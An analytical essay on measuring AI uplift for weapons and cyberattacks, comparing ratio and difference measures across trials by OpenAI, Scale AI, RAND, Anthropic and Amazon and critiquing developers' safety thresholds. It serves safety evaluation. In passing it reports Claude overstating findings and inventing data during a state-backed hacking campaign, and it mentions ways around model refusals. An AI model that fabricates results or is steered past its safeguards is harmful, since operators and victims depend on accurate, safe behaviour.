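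The difference can also change if the graders report percentages. With the easy questions added, the maximum is 120 points, so the averages are 33% and 58% and the difference is 25 percentage points. If the graders had instead added 100 points' worth of questions that nobody could answer, the averages would be 10% and 25%. The difference would then be 15 percentage points, half the original, while the ratio would still be 2.5. Anyone comparing scores from two studies therefore needs to know how many of the questions were very easy or very hard.

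OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example of a scored trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, all of whom could use the internet, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Graders scored the accuracy of their answers to five research tasks from 1 to 10. The average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

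Because the lowest mark was 1, a ratio of these scores would depend on how the graders numbered the scale. An increase in the average from 4 to 4.88 would be a rise of 22%, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 9, the increase would be from 3 to 3.88, a rise of 29%. OpenAI reported differences, which avoids this problem, but the points weren't equal steps. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced ones, so clearing one early obstacle could be worth several points. An average gain of 0.88 might mean that many people improved slightly or that a few got past the first step.

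Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Graders gave higher marks for completeness to people with GPT-4: experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. OpenAI suggested this might reflect how much people wrote down, since models produce long answers and people searching the web don't record everything they find. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this as a threat to such trials, because fluent or wordy text can earn marks without a gain in the skill the researchers want to measure.

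### The pass mark

The attributable fraction and the probability of necessity both concern successes, so neither is defined for an average score. You can't tell from an average of 50 how many people succeeded. To use either measure, somebody first has to decide which scores count as success.

The two invented models below both raise the average score from 20 to 50. Model X spreads scores across the whole range, while model Y brings nearly everyone to 50 and helps nobody reach a high score.

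| Pass mark | Pass without a model | Pass with X | Pass with Y | Attributable fraction for X | Attributable fraction for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 90% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 13% | 70% | 94% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 90 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.90 | 0 |

If a plan needs 50 points to work, Y is the more dangerous model, and the probability that Y was necessary for a given success is between 0.86 and 0.93. If it needs 70, Y adds no successes, and the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. For X, a higher pass mark raises the attributable fraction but shrinks the risk difference from 59 percentage points to 9. Someone who chose the pass mark after seeing the scores could therefore make either model look harmless or alarming.

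OpenAI's trial shows how hard it is to choose a cut-off. In principle, only a score of 10 meant that a participant had completed the task, but OpenAI treated 8 as the level of concern. On nearly every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences weren't statistically significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results. OpenAI learned little from cut-offs of 9 and 10, because hardly anyone scored that high on four of the five tasks. UK AISI counted a laboratory plan as feasible from 5 out of 10. The scales differ, so a 5 on UK AISI's isn't necessarily easier to reach than an 8 on OpenAI's.

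The best pass mark is the lowest score at which the plan would work, and experts should set it before the trial. If they can't agree on one, researchers can report the success rates at several marks, as in the table. The choice of pass mark also matters in Anthropic's graded trial of weapons-acquisition plans and Amazon's expert-rated study, because both informed safety decisions.

### The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy

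*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI supplies training data and tests for AI models.

The researchers used eight sets of questions and two groups of people. Ten people without science backgrounds worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having the models and not having them. Alternating is a good way to allow for differences in ability, because it compares each person with themselves, but ten people is a small group to generalise from, however many questions they answered. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one coding task each, with or without models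 at random.

The paper calls the interval around 4.16 an "odds-ratio confidence interval". A new calculation from the two accuracies, about 5% and 17%, supports reading 4.16 as an odds ratio. Multiplying the 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives about 21%, while multiplying its odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, much closer to the reported 17%. The paper describes the statistical models used to analyse participants' writing and mood, but doesn't specify the one used to calculate 4.16. Scale AI's web page for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without mentioning odds or giving the two accuracies.

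Accuracy was 5% without models and 17% with them, so the difference is 12 percentage points, the ratio is 3.4, the attributable fraction is 0.71 and causal power is 0.13. If the baseline was exactly 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with models, a gain of 7 to 22 points. The effect is large on any of these measures, but people with models still got 83% of the questions wrong.

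These are rates per question, so they don't give the share of people who could complete a whole project. Suppose an attacker had to get five such questions right in a row, each with the same independent chance. The attacker would succeed about 3 times in 10 million at 5% accuracy and about 1,400 times in 10 million at 17%. The ratio would grow from 3.4 to about 450, while the difference would shrink from 12 percentage points to about 0.014. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows that a ratio per question is a poor guide to the ratio for a project.

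The separate tests gave very different results. The last two columns are new calculations.

| Test | Average score without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Coding task from ABC-Bench ("Fragment") | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
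| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 |

The paper says that the gap was "even larger" on the pathogen test than on the virology test. The difference was larger, but the ratio was not. Long-Form Virology was the only test on which models didn't help, and the researchers think this was because they had given both groups the key scientific article. The article may have given people without models much of what a model would have supplied.

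Marking rules affect the ratio too. On the virology and pathogen tests, each question listed several statements, and participants had to pick all the correct ones and no others. Suppose a question has five statements, and people judge each one correctly 55% of the time without models and 77% with them. If the judgements are independent, they get the whole question right 5% and 27% of the time, which is close to the virology result. A grader who gave a mark for each statement would report 55% and 77%. The difference happens to be 22 points under both rules, but the ratio is 5.4 when marking whole questions and 1.4 when marking each statement. The researchers also measured partial correctness by counting how many changes each answer needed, and people with models did better on that as well.

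Novices with models outscored the experts on both of these tests, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

### What a speed-up means for success

Time has a true zero, so a ratio of times is meaningful. In RAND's cyber trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without. Technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant.

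A speed-up raises the chance of success only if there is a deadline. Suppose the model divides everyone's time by the same number, s. The same people would then finish in time as if they had worked without the model and had s times as long. Participants in the RAND trial had eight hours, so a speed-up of 2.2 would have the same effect as extending the deadline to 17.6 hours. The size of that effect depends on how many people would have finished between hour 8 and hour 17.6 without the model.

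If the chance of finishing in the next hour is the same throughout, for everyone still working, the formula is

p1 = 1 − (1 − p0)^s.

| Finish in time without the model | Finish in time with a speed-up of 2.2 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.2 points | 2.2 |
| 10% | 21% | 11 points | 2.1 |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points | 1.6 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points | 1.1 |

Under this assumption, the speed-up is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the assumption often fails. For example, a model might make everyone 2.2 times faster at a task with an eight-hour deadline. If everyone would need between 9 and 12 hours alone, they would all miss the deadline without the model and meet it with the model, so the risk difference is 100 percentage points. If everyone would need at least 20 hours alone, they would all miss it either way, so the risk difference is 0.

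Outside a trial, the deadline may be the point where an attacker runs out of money or patience, or gets caught. For an attacker with no deadline, saving time would make success earlier but no more likely. That can still matter, because defenders have less time to fix a weakness or notice the attack. OpenAI's trial allowed five hours and only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time, so saving time could hardly have changed how many finished. OpenAI also found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time.

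RAND's speed-ups also leave out everyone who failed, which can hide a real effect. Suppose 20 people in 100 finish without the model, taking four hours on average. With the model, the same 20 take two hours on average, and another 20, who would have failed without it, take six. The average for finishers is four hours in both groups, so the model appears to save no time, even though it doubled the number of successes and halved the average time of the original 20.

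A better method is to compare the share of people who have finished at each point in time, counting those who never finish as unfinished throughout. Hong and colleagues did this for the Active Site trial and found that people with models finished cell culture sooner (one-sided P = 0.012). In three of the other tasks, fewer than half the people in each group finished, so those tasks had no median time.

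RAND's result was out of date a month after the trial was published because of new AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves instead of only giving advice. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each of them in under an hour, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of cybersecurity, for less than $20 in total. Comparing this with the original trial can't give an exact speed-up, because nobody knows how long the many people who failed the harder chains would have taken, but the change in the chance of success is plainly large.

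### Which average, and how many mistakes?

Even when everyone finishes, the estimate of time saved depends on how researchers average it. Suppose one step of an attack takes one hour without the model and two with it, and another takes ten hours without the model and five with it. The model doubles the time for the first step and halves it for the second. The average of the two ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which looks like a 25% slowdown. Their geometric mean (the square root of 2 × 0.5) is 1, which looks like no effect. But the total time falls from 11 hours to 7, a saving of 36%.

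In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) shows that these summaries can have opposite signs and recommends comparing totals, because managers want to know how many hours they saved. Total time is also the relevant measure for an attacker who has to complete every step. Lijo recalculated the results of a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks with or without AI. The same data gave a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how Lijo defined the effect.

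The share of tasks on which AI saved time was even less certain, and could have been anywhere from 3% to 82%. METR's developers did each task only once, so nobody observed the time with AI and the time without it for the same task. The probability of necessity has a wide range for the same reason.

People can also save time by not checking the model's work. Lijo describes two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6 minutes, leaving both mistakes in. Lijo also cites a trial in which consultants did a task chosen to be hard for the model. Those with the model were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. An attacker who finishes a faulty plan in half the time hasn't gained anything, so a study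 of time saved should also report how many of the finished plans would work.

### "The AI did most of the work"

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort, mostly by choosing targets and approving the main steps.

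These figures measure Claude's share of the work, which is easy to mistake for uplift. A taxi does nearly all the work of getting a passenger to the station, but the passenger might have caught the same train by taking the bus. To measure uplift, we would need to know what the group would have achieved without Claude, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that 5 of the 30 intrusions succeeded and that Claude did 85 percent of the work.

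| What the group would have done without the model | Targets | Successful intrusions | Extra intrusions due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired more people and run the same campaign | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Run a smaller campaign with the same success rate | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Tried the same targets and failed | 30 | 0 | 5 |

Claude's share of the work is the same in every row, but the attributable fraction could be 0, 0.8 or 1. In the smaller-campaign case, the model doesn't change the chance of success against any one target, and all the extra harm comes from the larger number of attempts.

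The share also depends on what we count. For the stage in which Claude found and exploited a weakness, Anthropic lists one to four hours of work by the AI and two to ten minutes by a person, so the person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. The person's share of the decisions to go ahead would be much larger. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. An AI that made thousands of useless requests would have a larger share of the requests without getting closer to its target. Claude wasted some effort in this campaign by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data, which the attackers then had to check.

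A tiny share of the work can also decide whether an attack succeeds. If an attacker can do all but one step alone, a single correct answer from a model may turn certain failure into success. The model has then done perhaps 1% of the work, but its effect on that attacker's outcome is as large as possible.

A share of work gives a rough upper limit on how much labour the model saved. If each of Claude's operations would have taken a person as much effort as each operation people did themselves, the group could run 5 to 10 times as many campaigns with the same staff. The true figure is probably lower. Most of the group's tools were standard open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, which already automate much of the work. Claude may also have done things that human attackers wouldn't have bothered with.

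Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially, and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. That may well be right, but a campaign by a well-resourced state group is weak evidence for it, because such a group might have succeeded without AI. The later RAND tests are better evidence about novices, because the agents solved the harder challenges that nearly everyone in the earlier trial had failed. However, nobody was defending the target systems in those tests, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that AI may also be helping defenders.

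## How does the measure decide whether a safety threshold is crossed?

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards two new models needed. Its policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Their plans scored 25% on average without a model, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic divided each model's score by the score without a model and compared the ratios with numerical triggers. In a study published in July 2026, Amazon subtracted scores instead. For some models, only one of these methods would lead to stronger safeguards.

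### Anthropic's triggers

Each group in the trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan. Everyone could use the internet, and the model groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

Anthropic had concluded from an analysis of the threat that uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable. "Total uplift" of at least 5×, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4, both within the acceptable range.

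If raw uplift means the difference between two average scores, no model could have reached either of the upper triggers in this trial. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so with a control average of 25%, the ratio could be at most 4 and the difference at most 0.75. Even to exceed 2.8×, a model had to raise the average above 70%, which is 45 points above the control group, whereas Opus 4 raised it by 38 points.

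The upper triggers are within reach only if the control group averages 20% or less. At exactly 20%, a perfect score with the model meets both, because 100/20 is 5 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.8. Below 20%, the ratio trigger is always the easier one to meet. To see why, let c be the control average and m the average with the model, both between 0 and 1. If m − c is at least 0.8, then c is at most 0.2, because m can't be more than 1. So for any c above zero,

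m/c = 1 + (m − c)/c ≥ 1 + 0.8/0.2 = 5.

A difference of 0.8 always comes with a ratio of at least 5, so the raw-uplift trigger is redundant unless the control group scores zero, which makes the ratio undefined. A ratio of 5 can come with a much smaller difference, such as 0.04 for a rise from 1% to 5%.

These limits apply to the trial's own scale, but Anthropic may have meant a different one, since it doesn't define "total" or "raw" in its triggers. Total uplift may refer to the whole process from first plan to finished attack, for which Anthropic says it estimates success rates with and without a model. The success rate for that process without a model is probably far below 20%, so a fivefold increase is possible, even if the model helps only modestly at each step. In a five-step process, a model that multiplies the chance of success at each step by 1.38 multiplies the overall chance by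 about 5. A raw gain of 0.8 over the whole process would mean that at least four in five attackers succeeded, which is hard to imagine for novices.

Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is much weaker evidence than a real attempt, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It used a similar trigger anyway to be cautious. This choice is cautious if help with a plan overstates help with an attack, but the ceiling on the scores makes the 5× trigger impossible to reach, which is not cautious.

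The 2.8× level was reachable, but small changes in the marking could have put Opus 4 above it. Suppose 5 of the 100 available points were so easy that everyone earned them. If the graders had left those points out, the averages would have been 20 and 58 out of 95, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio would also have been about 2.9 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, with Opus 4's group still at 63%.

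Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, whether or not they used Claude. If success required a plan with no critical failures, nobody in any group succeeded. That would be only mildly reassuring, because by a new calculation, zero successes among 10 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

### Amazon's minimum gain

Amazon's safety framework refers to "material" uplift, and Gupta and colleagues defined a test for it. Experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that each stage and the whole plan would succeed. Uplift was material if the model raised at least one of these metrics by 10% of its range (1 point on the 11-point scale or 10 percentage points of likelihood). The increase also had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for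 the number of comparisons.

The same metric had to pass both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise a plan they had written without it. Only the radiological scenarios met this test. The chemical scenarios failed because the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the science.

The number of participants is slightly unclear. The paper's method section reports 527 "usable red teams" and its conclusion reports 527 participants, but the group sizes in its results add up to 531. Participants seem to have written plans individually, so a "team" was probably one person. Each of the four domains had three groups of 35 to 49 people.

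Gupta and colleagues required both comparisons to agree to be confident that the improvement was real. But attackers can choose how to use a model, and in at least one domain the two kinds of help had statistically significant effects in opposite directions. If a model greatly helped people write new plans but made existing plans worse, it would not count as providing material uplift under this rule, even though an attacker could start from scratch.

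The minimum also applies to the measured gain, which differs from the true gain by chance. Suppose the model truly adds 10 points to one metric in both comparisons. Each measured gain falls short of 10 about half the time, and both reach 10 between a quarter and half of the time, depending on how closely their errors are related. The rule partly makes up for this by counting a pass on any metric, but it still misses many models whose true effect is near the minimum.

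In response to the positive result, Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of radiological request that had produced the uplift, updated its content filters and repeated the tests. The new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Each rule on the other's data

Applied to the same results, the two rules often disagree. The table compares Anthropic's ratio triggers with the size of gain that Amazon required.

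| Case | Ratio | Difference | Anthropic's triggers | Amazon's minimum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4: 25% to 42% | 1.70 | 17 points | Acceptable | Met |
| Opus 4: 25% to 63% | 2.53 | 38 points | Acceptable | Met |
| Invented: 1% to 5% | 5 | 4 points | Significant added risk | Not met |
| Invented: 0.01% to 1% | 100 | 0.99 points | Significant added risk | Not met |
| Invented: 90% to 99% | 1.1 | 9 points | Acceptable | Not met |

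Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with the weaker safeguards, raised the average score from 25% ± 13% to 42% ± 11%. That 17-point gain is well over Amazon's 10 points, and it would probably have been statistically significant too. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the P value, calculated here as a single comparison, is about 0.01. Amazon's full rule can't be applied to this trial, because no group revised existing plans.

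Which rule is stricter depends on the control group's score. If the control group scores c, a fivefold increase is a gain of 4c, which equals 10 percentage points when c is 2.5%. An improving model reaches Anthropic's 5× threshold first if c is below 2.5%, and Amazon's 10-point threshold first if c is higher. For the 2.8× level, the two rules coincide when c is about 5.6%. The ratio is therefore the more cautious rule only for attacks that almost nobody can carry out without the model.

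In Amazon's study, technical experts estimated that the biological plans people wrote from scratch with the model had, on average, a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the control group's plans had no chance of doing either, the gains would have been 7 and 2.6 percentage points, both below the 10-point minimum. If the control group's chance of causing mass casualties had been 0.5%, the model would have raised it more than fivefold, but the increase still wouldn't have counted as material. Gupta and colleagues report differences rather than control averages, so readers can't work out the ratios.

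Amazon also ran a test without a control group, comparing the experts' estimates for plans made with the model to the record of real plots. For example, 3 of 42 known radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so the level for that domain was 7%. For chemical plots it was 55%, because 214 of 387 led to the use of an agent.

| Domain | Weapon used: level from past plots | Weapon used: plans with the model | Mass casualties: level from past plots | Mass casualties: plans with the model |
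|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |

This test measures only p1, the chance of success with the model, not uplift. The chemical plans exceeded the level for mass casualties although the study found no material chemical uplift. Plans written with only a search engine might have exceeded it too. The test also requires a lower chance of success in domains where past attackers usually failed, so an estimate of 23% is high enough for a radiological weapon but would be far too low for a chemical one.

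### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for them. A rough calculation, using the same assumptions about the ± figures, supports that decision. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and from about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, so only Opus 4's interval includes 2.8.

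Amazon, by contrast, treats uplift as material only if the data show a statistically significant gain, so an inconclusive result counts as no material uplift. If Anthropic had required strong evidence that the ratio was above 2.8, it would have cleared Opus 4.

The burden of proof also affects how large a trial a developer has reason to run. If a developer needs significant evidence of danger before adding safeguards, a small trial makes it less likely that it will have to add them. A company that believes its model is safe has a reason to pay for a larger trial if it must add safeguards unless it can rule out the danger, because a small trial leaves more doubt. This more cautious rule can lead to filters on a harmless model that block honest researchers. But for attacks that could kill thousands of people, it is easier to defend than a rule that makes safeguards less likely when the evidence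 is weak.

### What the verbal thresholds measure

Most thresholds contain no number like 2.8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* all define their levels for chemical and biological weapons in words, but those words imply different measures. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its framework remains the foundation of its approach.

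| Developer | Wording | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Unclear, because help may or may not change the outcome |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" novices | Causal power: the share of would-be failures that become successes |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Risk difference, multiplied by the attempts and the damage per success |
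| Meta, high risk | "substantially contribute" to an attack | None of the measures, because it makes no comparison |
| Meta, critical risk | "uniquely enable" an attack | Probability of necessity close to 1 |

Suppose 1 novice in 1,000 would succeed without a model and 10 in 1,000 would succeed with it. The model gives counterfactual assistance, since it adds nine successes. But it enables only 9 of the 999 who would have failed, so someone who reads OpenAI's threshold as being about the typical novice could say the model hasn't reached it.

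Anthropic recommends that developers argue their users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. In this example, users become ten times as likely to succeed, but their chance of success rises by less than one percentage point. A developer could call the increase significant based on the ratio, or insignificant based on the difference.

Google DeepMind's wording avoids that ambiguity because it depends on damage. The model adds 90 expected deaths per attempt if a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, but only 0.09 if it would kill 10. The same uplift could therefore be above the threshold in the first case and below it in the second, which is right if the aim is to limit harm. However, someone has to estimate the number of attempts and the damage, since an uplift trial doesn't measure either. To decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release, Google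 DeepMind uses a different quantity, the increase in the likelihood of harm from the planned deployment.

Meta's first framework, from 2025, defined the thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Meta has since changed the wording to "substantially contribute". Taken literally, "uniquely enable" requires a very demanding form of necessity. If two companies' models could each give an attacker the missing help, neither model is unique, and both companies could conclude that they had not reached the threshold. The same problem arises when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the new wording, each model can count as reaching the threshold.

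The new wording has the opposite weakness, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that would have happened anyway. "Materially contribute" in the California and New York laws has the same problem. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two ways to reach Meta's critical level.

Meta limits this problem by considering only "net new" outcomes, meaning those an attacker could not bring about today at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. OpenAI has a similar condition for the kinds of risk it tracks. If "could not" means that p0 is zero, the attributable fraction is 1 no matter how few attackers the model helps. A company can use the condition to choose which harms to study, but not to decide how much uplift is too much.

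### Numbers for AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI do give numbers for one kind of risk, that AI will speed up AI research. Part of Anthropic's trigger is a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. OpenAI's critical level includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

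Anthropic's policy uses "double" the progress to mean two years' progress in one. In its example of a year's progress, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that progress means 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold growth (2 × 9).

Companies probably find it easier to set numerical thresholds here because they can track their own research from month to month. They have no similar record of how often people try to make biological weapons, or how often those attempts fail.

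### Judgement and many tests

Developers can reply that no single number decides these cases, so the choice of measure in any one trial matters little. OpenAI says its decisions reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In the decision on Opus 4, for example, the planning trial was only one of several tests.

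| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× acceptable, 5× significant | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

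Anthropic gave little weight to two of these tests. It thought that the questions with images were too easy to be informative, because even its previous model had beaten the experts, and that the grading of the weapons questions was unreliable. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models over three days and reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process. On all this evidence, stronger protection for Opus 4 was reasonable, and applying the 2.8× rule mechanically would have led to a worse decision.

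Even with more tests, a developer still has to choose a measure for each one. Virology task 2 counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of them would solve the task 67% of the time. Meta allows ten attempts at simple hacking challenges and considers the risk moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% in every category. If the attempts are again independent and the challenges are equally hard, a 13% success rate per attempt is enough to reach 75%. Which figure is the better description depends on whether an attacker can keep trying and can recognise a correct answer.

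A company has to judge both how much the model helps and how much help is too much. To estimate how much the model helps, it should use every test it has and give less weight to the poor ones. More tests can't settle how much help is too much, but the company could say in advance that it will add safeguards if its best estimate of the increase in expected deaths per year is above a certain number. It could still use judgement in making that estimate. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether the company discounted a test because it was flawed or because the result was inconvenient.

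Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In its 2026 policy, it says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has reached a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

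### How companies decided in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes no uplift trial. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks because it did not think the model was more capable overall than its existing Claude Mythos 5. The company says it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials when the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

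Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the threshold for known weapons. It treated Opus 5 as having reached the threshold because the model is more capable than earlier ones it had already treated that way. Opus 5 scored 80.2% and 87.2% on the two virology tasks, and 59% on the questions with images, where experts average 22.1%. The necessary safeguards were already in place, so Anthropic had less need to know for certain whether the model had reached the threshold.

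That is a sensible way to save time when the answer would not change the decision, but it leaves p0 and p1 unknown. Anthropic believes its safeguards make the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible. To check this, a reader would need to know how much harm the model could add without safeguards and how often the safeguards fail.

Anthropic did have to decide whether Opus 5 had reached the threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise help. The test therefore compares a team that has the model with a team that has an expert, and neither team needs to be likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not reached the threshold, mainly because it judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model.

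The evidence for that ranking was mixed. Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on several automated tests, and slightly better on some. In a separate experiment, the models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. The experiment had only three runs, and it compared two models with each other rather than people with and without a model. Even if Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, it could still cross the threshold if Mythos 5 is far above it.

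OpenAI made its decision about Astra, then an upcoming model, without using a measure of uplift. In August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own evaluations and experts' assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity. It then tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

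A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Both criteria describe what the model can do alone. They are a good guide to uplift for novices, because almost none of them could do these things without the model, so p0 is close to zero and the risk difference is nearly equal to p1. For a state hacking group that already finds such flaws, the same result would overstate how much the model adds to the chance of success, although the group might still use the model to attack more targets.

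## Which baseline should the model be compared with?

When OpenAI tests whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, it compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools available in 2021. The same model would seem to add much less if the comparison group could use last month's AI models, because the choice of baseline changes p0 and therefore every measure of uplift.

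In an invented example, 6% of attackers succeed with a newly released model.

| What attackers have without the new model | p0 | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 4 points | 3 | 0.67 |
| The AI models of an earlier year | 3% | 3 points | 2 | 0.50 |
| The best model already available | 5% | 1 point | 1.2 | 0.17 |

All three rows are correct. The first gives the effect of AI as a whole, including the new model, and the last gives the effect of this one release. If a company had to add safeguards whenever a model at least doubled the success rate, it would have to add them under the first two baselines but not the third.

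### No AI, an earlier year, or the best model available

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides baselines into two kinds. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper also reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which kind they use.

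The year of a fixed baseline can matter a lot. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which would include GPT-4. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. A model only as helpful as GPT-4 would therefore give no uplift on Anthropic's baseline, but might give some on OpenAI's. OpenAI also fixes every kind of tool at 2021, while Anthropic's example mentions only AI. If other hacking tools or laboratory services have improved since 2021, OpenAI's comparison could count that improvement as uplift from the model.

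A trial can't recreate the conditions of 2021, before AI chatbots were widely used. Active Site blocked AI models on the control group's laptops, but search engines now show AI-written answers, and people may remember what they learned from a chatbot. Analysts can use historical records instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past frequencies, incident reports and case studies to estimate the chance of each step in an attack without language models, and an expert reviews each scenario. This approach probably works better for cybercrime, which has many recorded cases, than for biological weapons, which have few. It can't supply an ordinary baseline for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

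The best available model is easier to test, because researchers can give it to the control group, but they have to decide whether to leave its safeguards on. A weaker model that answers may help attackers more than a stronger one that refuses. To estimate what attackers can do now, researchers should test the available models as attackers would find them, and let the control group use any known ways around the refusals.

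### When a competitor releases first

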